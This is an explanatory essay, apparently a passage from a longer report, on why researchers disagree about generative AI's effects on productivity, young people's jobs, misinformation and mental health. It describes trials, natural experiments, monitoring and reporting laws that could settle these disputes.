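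The researchers' politics may explain some of the disagreement. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the project and found that teams in favour of immigration reported more positive effects than teams against it. Five choices about method accounted for about two thirds of the difference. However, the two groups' average estimates were close until Borjas and Breznau adjusted for differences between the teams, especially their academic disciplines.

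Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl argue in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* that a coding error excluded four teams that contradicted the pattern, and that the effect is no longer statistically significant once the error is corrected. They also tried 81 alternative versions of the analysis and found no significant effect in any, according to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reject the criticism in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, so researchers disagree about the same data here too. A result that depends so heavily on a few teams and one set of adjustments is weak evidence of political bias, though it doesn't show that there was none.

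Stricter instructions don't necessarily bring researchers' estimates closer together. In Huntington-Klein, Portner and McCarthy's *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (2025), 146 teams estimated the effect of a policy three times. With few restrictions, the middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points. When the organisers prescribed a research design, the range grew to 4.0 points, largely because teams didn't follow the instructions exactly. It fell to 2.4 points when the teams also received pre-cleaned data. Decisions that readers rarely hear about, such as which records to delete, can therefore matter as much as the choice of statistical method.

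These projects may exaggerate the problem, because organisers tend to choose questions on which analysts are likely to differ. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) instead sampled 100 published studies from across these fields. Independent analysts did 504 reanalyses, at least five for each study. Only 34% produced nearly the same effect size as the original, but 74% reached the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

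If research on AI is similar, differences in analysis will more often change a finding from "AI had an effect" to "we can't tell" than from a benefit to a harm. Reanalysis also confirmed conclusions from experiments more often than those from observational data. This is a reason to expect observers to agree more about trials of AI at work than about AI's effect on young people's jobs, where controlling for education halves one of the main estimates.

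Having AI do the analysis doesn't remove the problem either. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), 86% of AI analyses of the red-card data favoured the conclusion that darker-skinned players get more red cards, compared with 76% of the human analyses. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes research in which AI analysts' results varied about as widely as those of human teams, and researchers could shift the results by changing the model or its persona. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) points out that when analyses take little effort, it is easier to run many and report only the convenient ones. It also becomes practical to publish the full range of results.

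### Who gains from which answer?

Some people who study AI have a financial reason to prefer one answer. Brynjolfsson thinks AI's benefits have begun to appear in American productivity figures. He also co-founded Workhelix, which helps businesses adopt AI, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. Iscenko and Curto Millet, who blame interest rates more than AI for the decline in young people's jobs, work for Google, which sells AI. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also publish research on the effects of their own products.

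Critics have interests too. A charity that fights misinformation can make a stronger case to donors if misinformation is growing. A researcher known for warning about chatbots may lose invitations and grants if the danger turns out to be small. Bad news can also help sell products. The researchers who reported that 95% of organisations got no return from AI were developing or selling an alternative at the time. The Decoder, which raised the matter of Workhelix, advertises "hype-free coverage" to subscribers, so it has a commercial reason to report doubts about AI.

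It isn't always clear which answer a financial interest favours. Brynjolfsson also co-wrote the best-known study suggesting that AI has reduced employment among young people. That finding makes AI look harmful but also powerful, and looking powerful could attract customers to a company like Workhelix.

Interests do matter on average. In medicine, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found in a 2017 review that manufacturer-sponsored studies reported favourable results for a drug or device about 27% more often than other studies. But a sponsored study can still be right, and readers can use Bayes' theorem to work out how much to discount it.

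Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a program saves time. An independent researcher would report a saving 90% of the time if the program saves time and 20% of the time if it doesn't, so a positive report raises your probability to 82%. A researcher paid by the seller would also report a saving 90% of the time if the program saves time, but 60% of the time if it doesn't, so the same report raises your probability only to 60%. The payment makes the report weaker evidence, but it is still evidence that the program saves time.

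A researcher's stake in a claim should worry readers less when they can check the claim themselves. Anyone can redo Iscenko and Curto Millet's calculation of how a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest age group, and the answer doesn't depend on who employs the two researchers. Outsiders can't check the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of its research, so they have to rely more on the people involved. When neither side trusts the other's research choices, the two sides can design a study together.

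In the vaccine scare, the financial incentive was to find harm. Wakefield had received money from lawyers who were preparing to sue vaccine manufacturers, and he hadn't disclosed it in the 1998 paper. That was a good reason to examine the paper closely, but only the later, larger studies could show whether the vaccine caused autism.

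## What monitoring would settle which dispute?

Researchers could settle whether the MMR vaccine causes autism because the question was definite and somebody had kept the records. In 2019 Anders Hviid and colleagues compared autism diagnoses among 657,461 Danish children. About 5% had not received the vaccine, and doctors diagnosed autism in them about as often as in the rest.

Nobody keeps a similar register of who uses chatbots, and whether generative AI has done "more good than harm" is a vague question, though some of the disputes within it are definite. For each of the four best-studied disputes, the table lists one quantity, a test researchers could run, and results each side would find hard to explain away.

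| Dispute | Quantity in dispute | Best feasible test | Result against people who see a large effect | Result against people who see little or none | Earliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Extra finished work per hour, after checking and corrections | Companies introduce AI in their offices in random order | Less than 1% more work | More than 5% more work | Late 2028 |
| Entry-level jobs | Change in the number of beginners hired | The same, at companies that hire thousands of beginners | Offices with AI hire as many beginners as offices still waiting | Offices with AI hire at least 10% fewer | Late 2028 |
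| Misinformation | Extra views of misleading posts | A platform hides AI-made misleading posts from random users | Other misleading posts replace nearly all the hidden ones | Other misleading posts replace fewer than half | Late 2027 |
| Mental health | Change in loneliness from ordinary use | Researchers pay several thousand people to stop using AI | Loneliness falls by clearly less than 0.1 standard deviations | Loneliness falls by 0.1 or more | Late 2027 |

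The cut-offs are examples, and a result between them would leave the dispute open. The dates assume that work starts in January 2027 and that companies cooperate, which they often don't.

### Drawing lots inside a company

A company that buys an AI tool usually can't train all its staff at once. Managers tend to choose who goes first, but they could draw lots instead. Suppose an insurer has 60 offices. It puts them in random order, gives the tool to the first ten, and adds ten more every two months, so the last ten wait ten months. In each period, researchers compare the offices that have the tool with those still waiting.

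Every office eventually gets the tool, and nobody has to give up one they already rely on. Having to do so was the problem in METR's second trial of programmers. Drawing lots for offices rather than individuals also captures the time colleagues spend checking one another's AI-assisted work.

The same lottery can test AI's effect on beginners' jobs. All 60 offices face the same interest rates, so if those with the tool hire fewer beginners than those waiting, interest rates can't be the reason. Existing studies compare firms that weren't assigned AI at random, and their results conflict. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) cites research by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that found junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard found no such difference in Denmark.

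Only a very large employer, or several together, could run the hiring test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in hiring, the offices with and without the tool would have to hire about 2,800 beginners in total before the last offices got it. The test could also miss some of the effect, because managers who know that AI is coming may stop hiring while they wait. If a head office froze hiring everywhere because of what it expects from AI, hiring would not differ between the two groups of offices.

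### Offering access at random

Outside a company, researchers can't tell people to use a chatbot, but they can offer one to a random half of a group, perhaps as a free subscription with a short lesson. Some people will ignore the offer, and some who don't get it will use a chatbot anyway. Comparing users with non-users would bring back the selection effect, so researchers compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, and then scale up the difference:

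effect of use = difference in outcome ÷ difference in the share who use a chatbot

Suppose the offer raises use from 20% to 60%, and average loneliness ends up 0.04 standard deviations higher in the group that got the offer. The offer changed whether 40 people in 100 used the product, so the effect on them is 0.04 ÷ 0.40 = 0.10 standard deviations. This calculation is valid only if the offer affects loneliness solely by changing use.

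The largest trial of chatbots and loneliness, reported in Fréget, Reshef and Senik's *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a random group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, split evenly between the two groups, according to Fortune (2026). People enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group.

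With groups this large, chance is unlikely to explain the result. It is much better evidence than a survey could provide that daily personal conversations with a chatbot don't benefit ordinary people, at least over a month. We can infer little from it about people who use AI for recipes and spreadsheets. The control group also had no daily task, and describing one's troubles every day might lower a person's mood even without a chatbot. A third group that kept a diary would have tested this.

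### Paying people to stop

When most interested people already use a product, researchers can take it away from some of them at random instead. The model for such trials is *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), in which Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues studied Facebook around the November 2018 American elections. They recruited 2,743 users and asked how much each would want to be paid to stay off Facebook for four weeks. The 61% who wanted less than $102 entered a draw. The economists paid the winners $102 to deactivate their accounts and checked that they did. Those who lost the draw kept using Facebook.

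People who left Facebook for the trial gained about an hour a day. Their well-being was 0.09 standard deviations higher than the control group's and their political views were less polarised, but they knew less about the news. After the trial, they used Facebook about 23% less than the control group.

The argument over social media continued after this. Facebook's critics could cite the gain in well-being, and its defenders could cite the loss of knowledge or the small size of the gain. Allcott, Gentzkow and a larger team then ran much bigger trials before the 2020 election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. According to *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, six weeks off Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with one week off. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041.

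A widely shared post on X called the results of the Facebook trial shocking, while Reason (2025) said they gave little evidence that social media hurts its users. Nobody in this exchange disputed the numbers. An effect of 0.060 standard deviations means that the average person who left Facebook felt better than about 52% of those who stayed. A larger trial can't settle whether that is a lot, because the answer depends on how much a small change matters when it may affect billions of people. Eight of the 27 researchers worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, which gave suspicious readers a reason to doubt the results altogether.

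Zhao and colleagues used the same design with ChatGPT users. The control group gave up AI for one day, partly so that both groups would feel they were taking part in the same thing. Of the people in the 14-day group who finished the trial, 81% kept to the rules throughout. Two weeks after the trial ended, that group reported using AI considerably less than the control group, but ChatGPT's own records showed no significant difference. Either people overstated how much they had cut down, or the 326 people who shared their records were too few to show the reduction. Future trials should collect such records from the start, because questionnaires alone could be misleading.

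A trial that could reliably detect an effect as small as the 0.10 that Zhao and colleagues found for loneliness would need about 1,570 people in each group at the end. If a fifth dropped out, it would have to start with about 3,900 people in total. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people to find 625 participants, so at the same rate a team would have to screen about 50,000. That would be expensive, but the Facebook and Instagram trials had more than 35,000 participants.

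### Bans and outages

Sometimes a government or a technical fault cuts off an AI tool for everyone in a place at once. After Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, OpenAI blocked it there for about four weeks. Researchers can compare what changed in Italy during the block with what changed in other countries over the same days.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT using programmers' public records on the code-sharing site GitHub. In their first paper, Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. In a later version, with more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and elsewhere, the less experienced Italians briefly did more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did less on routine tasks. Both versions studied the same ban, so the difference in findings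 came from the data and the analysis. Many Italians got round the ban with software that hid their location, which would make any effect look smaller.

Outages happen more often and don't depend on politics. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that share trading fell while ChatGPT was down, which suggests that some investors relied on it. But an outage lasts only a few hours, which is too short for companies to change their hiring plans.

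A slower kind of natural experiment uses differences between people that existed before ChatGPT. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) used American households' earlier browsing to predict which of them would adopt generative AI, then compared how browsing changed in households with high and low predicted adoption. They estimate that adoption substantially increased leisure browsing and left time spent on productive tasks online unchanged. Because earlier browsing wasn't randomly assigned, as access would be in a lottery, researchers have to argue that households with different habits would have changed in similar ways without ChatGPT. If they wouldn't have, the method fails.

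### The shrinking group of non-users

All these methods need people who don't use AI or who will stop using it, and there are fewer of them every year. Suppose a study offers a chatbot to randomly chosen people. If 20% of people already use one and the offer raises that to 60%, it changes the behaviour of 40 people in 100. Once 80% use one, the offer might raise the share only to 90%, changing the behaviour of ten in 100. For the same effect on users, the difference between people who got the offer and people who didn't is then a quarter as large, and researchers need 16 times as many people to detect it.

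The remaining non-users are also increasingly unusual. Someone who first tries a chatbot in 2027 because a researcher offers it free may react differently from someone who signed up in 2022. Paying existing users to stop avoids this problem, but stopping removes less and less of their exposure to AI. A browser extension can block chatbot websites, but not the AI in a bank's helpline or a colleague's emails.

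Even the best trial of individuals leaves out effects on people who don't use AI. Economists have a way to measure these effects, which Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues used to study help for young French job seekers. They randomly assigned each of 235 local areas a share of eligible job seekers to be offered help (none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all), then randomly chose who in each area would get the offer. This let them compare job seekers who got no offer across areas. Where many others had received help, those without it found it harder to get a job, so part of the programme's apparent benefit came from jobs they would otherwise have got.

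Researchers could vary the share of pupils with an AI tutor from town to town in the same way, and see whether marks or university places fell among pupils without one. This would have been much easier in 2022 than in 2026, when pupils in every town could use a chatbot on their phones.

Studying one person at a time can even make a net harm look like a benefit. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted to be paid to quit TikTok or Instagram on their own, but on average would have paid to have everyone at their university, themselves included, quit. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on chatbots.

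### Dashboards and usage reports

Most existing monitoring tracks trends rather than causes. For young people's jobs, the quickest source is Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which publishes monthly figures from ADP's payroll records. At launch, it covered more than 730 occupations at 25,000 firms, which had employed 4.6 million workers in November 2022. From November 2022 to April 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds shrank by 3.8% a year in occupations exposed to AI and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

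The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard can show within weeks whether the gap is widening, which took years with older statistics. But the lab states that the dashboard shows a correlation, not AI's effect. The dashboard also includes only firms with five years of payroll history, so it misses jobs at new companies. That five-year window moves forward each month. If the lab keeps that rule, by the end of 2027 the dashboard will have no data from before ChatGPT's release to use as a baseline.

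The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker follows 12 national indicators for signs that AI is causing explosive growth. In May 2026, the lab saw no evidence in seven, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two. One of the two was the rising share of income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. That share was rising long before ChatGPT, so "strong evidence" here means only that the indicator is moving as it would if AI were transforming the economy.

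The US Census Bureau regularly asks companies whether they have used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. Iscenko and Curto Millet report that among companies with at least 250 employees, the share that had done so rose from less than 6% in late 2023 to 12% in the third quarter of 2025. Yotzov and colleagues' survey defined AI more broadly and reported 69%, so researchers can learn more from changes within each survey than from comparing the two.

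Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on what people ask their chatbots to do. The reports are valuable because nobody else can see the conversations. The Stanford economists, for example, relied on Anthropic's data in their study of young workers. But each report covers only one company's users, the company decides what to count, and a conversation about a cover letter doesn't show whether the person got the job.

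The two sides of the jobs dispute want much the same monitoring. Iscenko and Curto Millet, who doubt that AI caused the decline, recommend tracking pay as well as employment, job postings as well as filled jobs, several measures of AI use, and changes in beginners' tasks. Tracking tasks matters because a company can keep its trainees but give them different work, which wouldn't show up in job counts.

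### Laws that require reports

Politicians have mostly tried to count layoffs. In November 2025, US senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley announced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. According to CIO Dive, the draft would make public companies and federal agencies report quarterly how many people they laid off largely because of AI. Warner promised "a clear picture of AI’s impact on the workforce" in his office's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). The bill does not appear to have become law. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) describes a bipartisan pair of senators still pushing for better data in July 2026.

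States have moved faster. Three require companies to disclose AI's role in layoffs, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). New York's legislature has also passed a bill that would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce, but in late August 2026 its sponsors were still asking the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

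These reports would not settle the dispute over beginners' jobs, because the gap in the ADP data came from reduced hiring, which layoff reports don't record. Employers also choose which reason to give for layoffs. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 American job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025, Giella reports. Some of that rise may reflect jobs actually lost to AI, but chief executives may also cite AI to investors rather than admit overspending, or blame the economy to avoid bad publicity.

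California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The first reports are due from July 2027. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because an operator that gets better at noticing distress will report more of them. It would be more useful alongside the number of users and a check on what happened to a sample of users after referral.

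The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. Its task is to summarise existing research every year. The panel can point out where evidence is missing, but it doesn't run trials and has no power to obtain companies' data.

### What platforms could reveal

The platforms hold the missing data on misinformation. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to a very large platform's internal data. The regulator checks their independence and data protection plans, then passes the request to the platform. The SIMODS team sent requests in January 2026 and had received no answer when it published its second measurement, according to Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*. Random samples of what people viewed would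 remove the distortion caused by searching for posts by keyword.

Better samples would measure how common misleading AI-made posts are, but not how much they add to the misleading content users see. That depends on the replacement rate, the share of these posts that would be replaced by misleading posts made without AI if they were removed. A platform could estimate this rate by hiding misleading AI-made posts from a random group of users. Suppose these users see 60 fewer such posts per 1,000 views than other users, but 45 more misleading posts made without AI. The replacement rate is then 45 ÷ 60, or 75%.

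This is one of the easier experiments to defend, because few people would object to seeing fewer videos of fake doctors. But it would not show what would have happened without generative AI, since the producers of those videos might have spent their time on other falsehoods. A platform would also have to run the experiment or let outsiders run it, even though the results might embarrass the company.

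### Linking chats to health records

Trials can measure small average effects on mood, but severe crises are too rare for trials to show whether chatbots affect them. If three people in 10,000 have a first psychotic episode each year, researchers would have to follow about 260,000 heavy chatbot users and as many similar light users for a year to detect a 50% higher rate among the heavy users. No team could pay that many people to change their habits, but researchers could study the existing records of people who consented.

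A chatbot company could ask users whether they will take part. For those who agree, it would send the dates and amounts of use to an independent body, which would match them with the users' hospital records, replace names with codes and delete the key. Researchers would analyse the matched data on a secure computer and could take away only totals. They could check whether crises become more common after a person starts using a chatbot heavily, or whether heavy use begins when the person is already ill. If companies and health services agreed on this in 2027, a first answer might come in 2029.

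Parts of this already work on a small scale. Fang and colleagues analysed more than 300,000 messages from their trial together with participants' answers about their well-being. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 326 of the 442 people who answered the last survey (almost three quarters) also shared their usage data, but they were paid volunteers who had already let researchers monitor their browsers. People who confide in a chatbot because they are ashamed of their thoughts may be the least likely to share their data, and researchers can't ask people who have died by suicide for consent.

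Privacy is the main objection, and replacing names with codes doesn't fully answer it. A person who writes about their town, job and divorce is easy to identify, and their former spouse never agreed to the data collection. Data collected for one purpose can also be used for another. In 2025 an American court made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted, because of a copyright lawsuit.

Researchers could reduce the privacy risk by never receiving the text of conversations. With only the dates and amounts of use, they could see whether crises follow heavy use, but not whether the chatbot encouraged a delusion. The company could classify the conversations itself and send only the categories, but then outsiders would have to trust its classification.

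Until such records exist, researchers can analyse ordinary surveys as if they came from a trial. They pick a starting date, match frequent users with similar people who use AI less, and compare the two groups later. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) did this with American adults in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* and found no link between AI use and later depressive symptoms. Their result may differ from the French trial's because the French participants talked to AI about personal matters every day, while most AI use is about something else. Matching can't account for differences that the survey didn't record, and Perlis and colleagues say they can't exclude harm to vulnerable people.

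### Agreeing on the test beforehand

Better data will settle less if each side decides afterwards what the data mean. Researchers can guard against this by publishing their plans first. The French team's plan in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) dates from early January 2026. Zhao and colleagues also registered a plan, but they then used all their surveys instead of just the first and last, as planned. They listed the change and reported that the planned method gave similar results. Without a published plan, nobody outside the team could have known that the method had changed.

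A bet also fixes in advance how a dispute will be settled. Brynjolfsson bet the economist Robert Gordon that US productivity growth in the private nonfarm business sector would average more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Gordon thought this unlikely because, by his figures, growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s. The stake is $400, but Brynjolfsson called it "more of a reputational bet" in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025).

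Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Growth averaged 2.3% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, so he would win even if it slowed to about 0.8% for the rest of the decade. But the bet doesn't test whether AI caused the growth. If AI adds half a percentage point a year from 2023 to 2029, it raises the ten-year average by only 0.35 points. A final average of 2.3% would then have been 1.95% without AI, still enough for him to win.

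An AI effect would not have to come from generative AI, either. Daniel Rock, Brynjolfsson's co-author on the J-curve paper, also expects Brynjolfsson to win the bet. But Rock thinks the AI showing up in the statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too new to show up. Gordon expects AI to raise productivity too, but much less than electricity or computers did, so he and Brynjolfsson disagree about the size of the effect, not its direction. A more informative bet would compare offices chosen by lottery to get AI early with offices that got it late.

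Opponents can also design a study together, an approach the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called *adversarial collaboration*. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data with Barbara Mellers as a neutral arbiter. They found that each had been partly right, because happiness levelled off at about $100,000 among the unhappiest fifth or so of people and kept rising with income among the rest.

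The dispute over young workers' jobs would suit this approach. The Stanford economists have payroll records, and Iscenko and Curto Millet have job postings. Before seeing new data, each team could write down how junior hiring in exposed occupations should respond if interest rates fall, and a third economist could do the analysis. If rates caused the decline, junior hiring should recover faster in exposed occupations than in others. If AI caused it, the gap between the two groups should remain. The test would work only if the teams also agreed on how long a recovery should take, since otherwise the side whose prediction failed could say the recovery needed more time.
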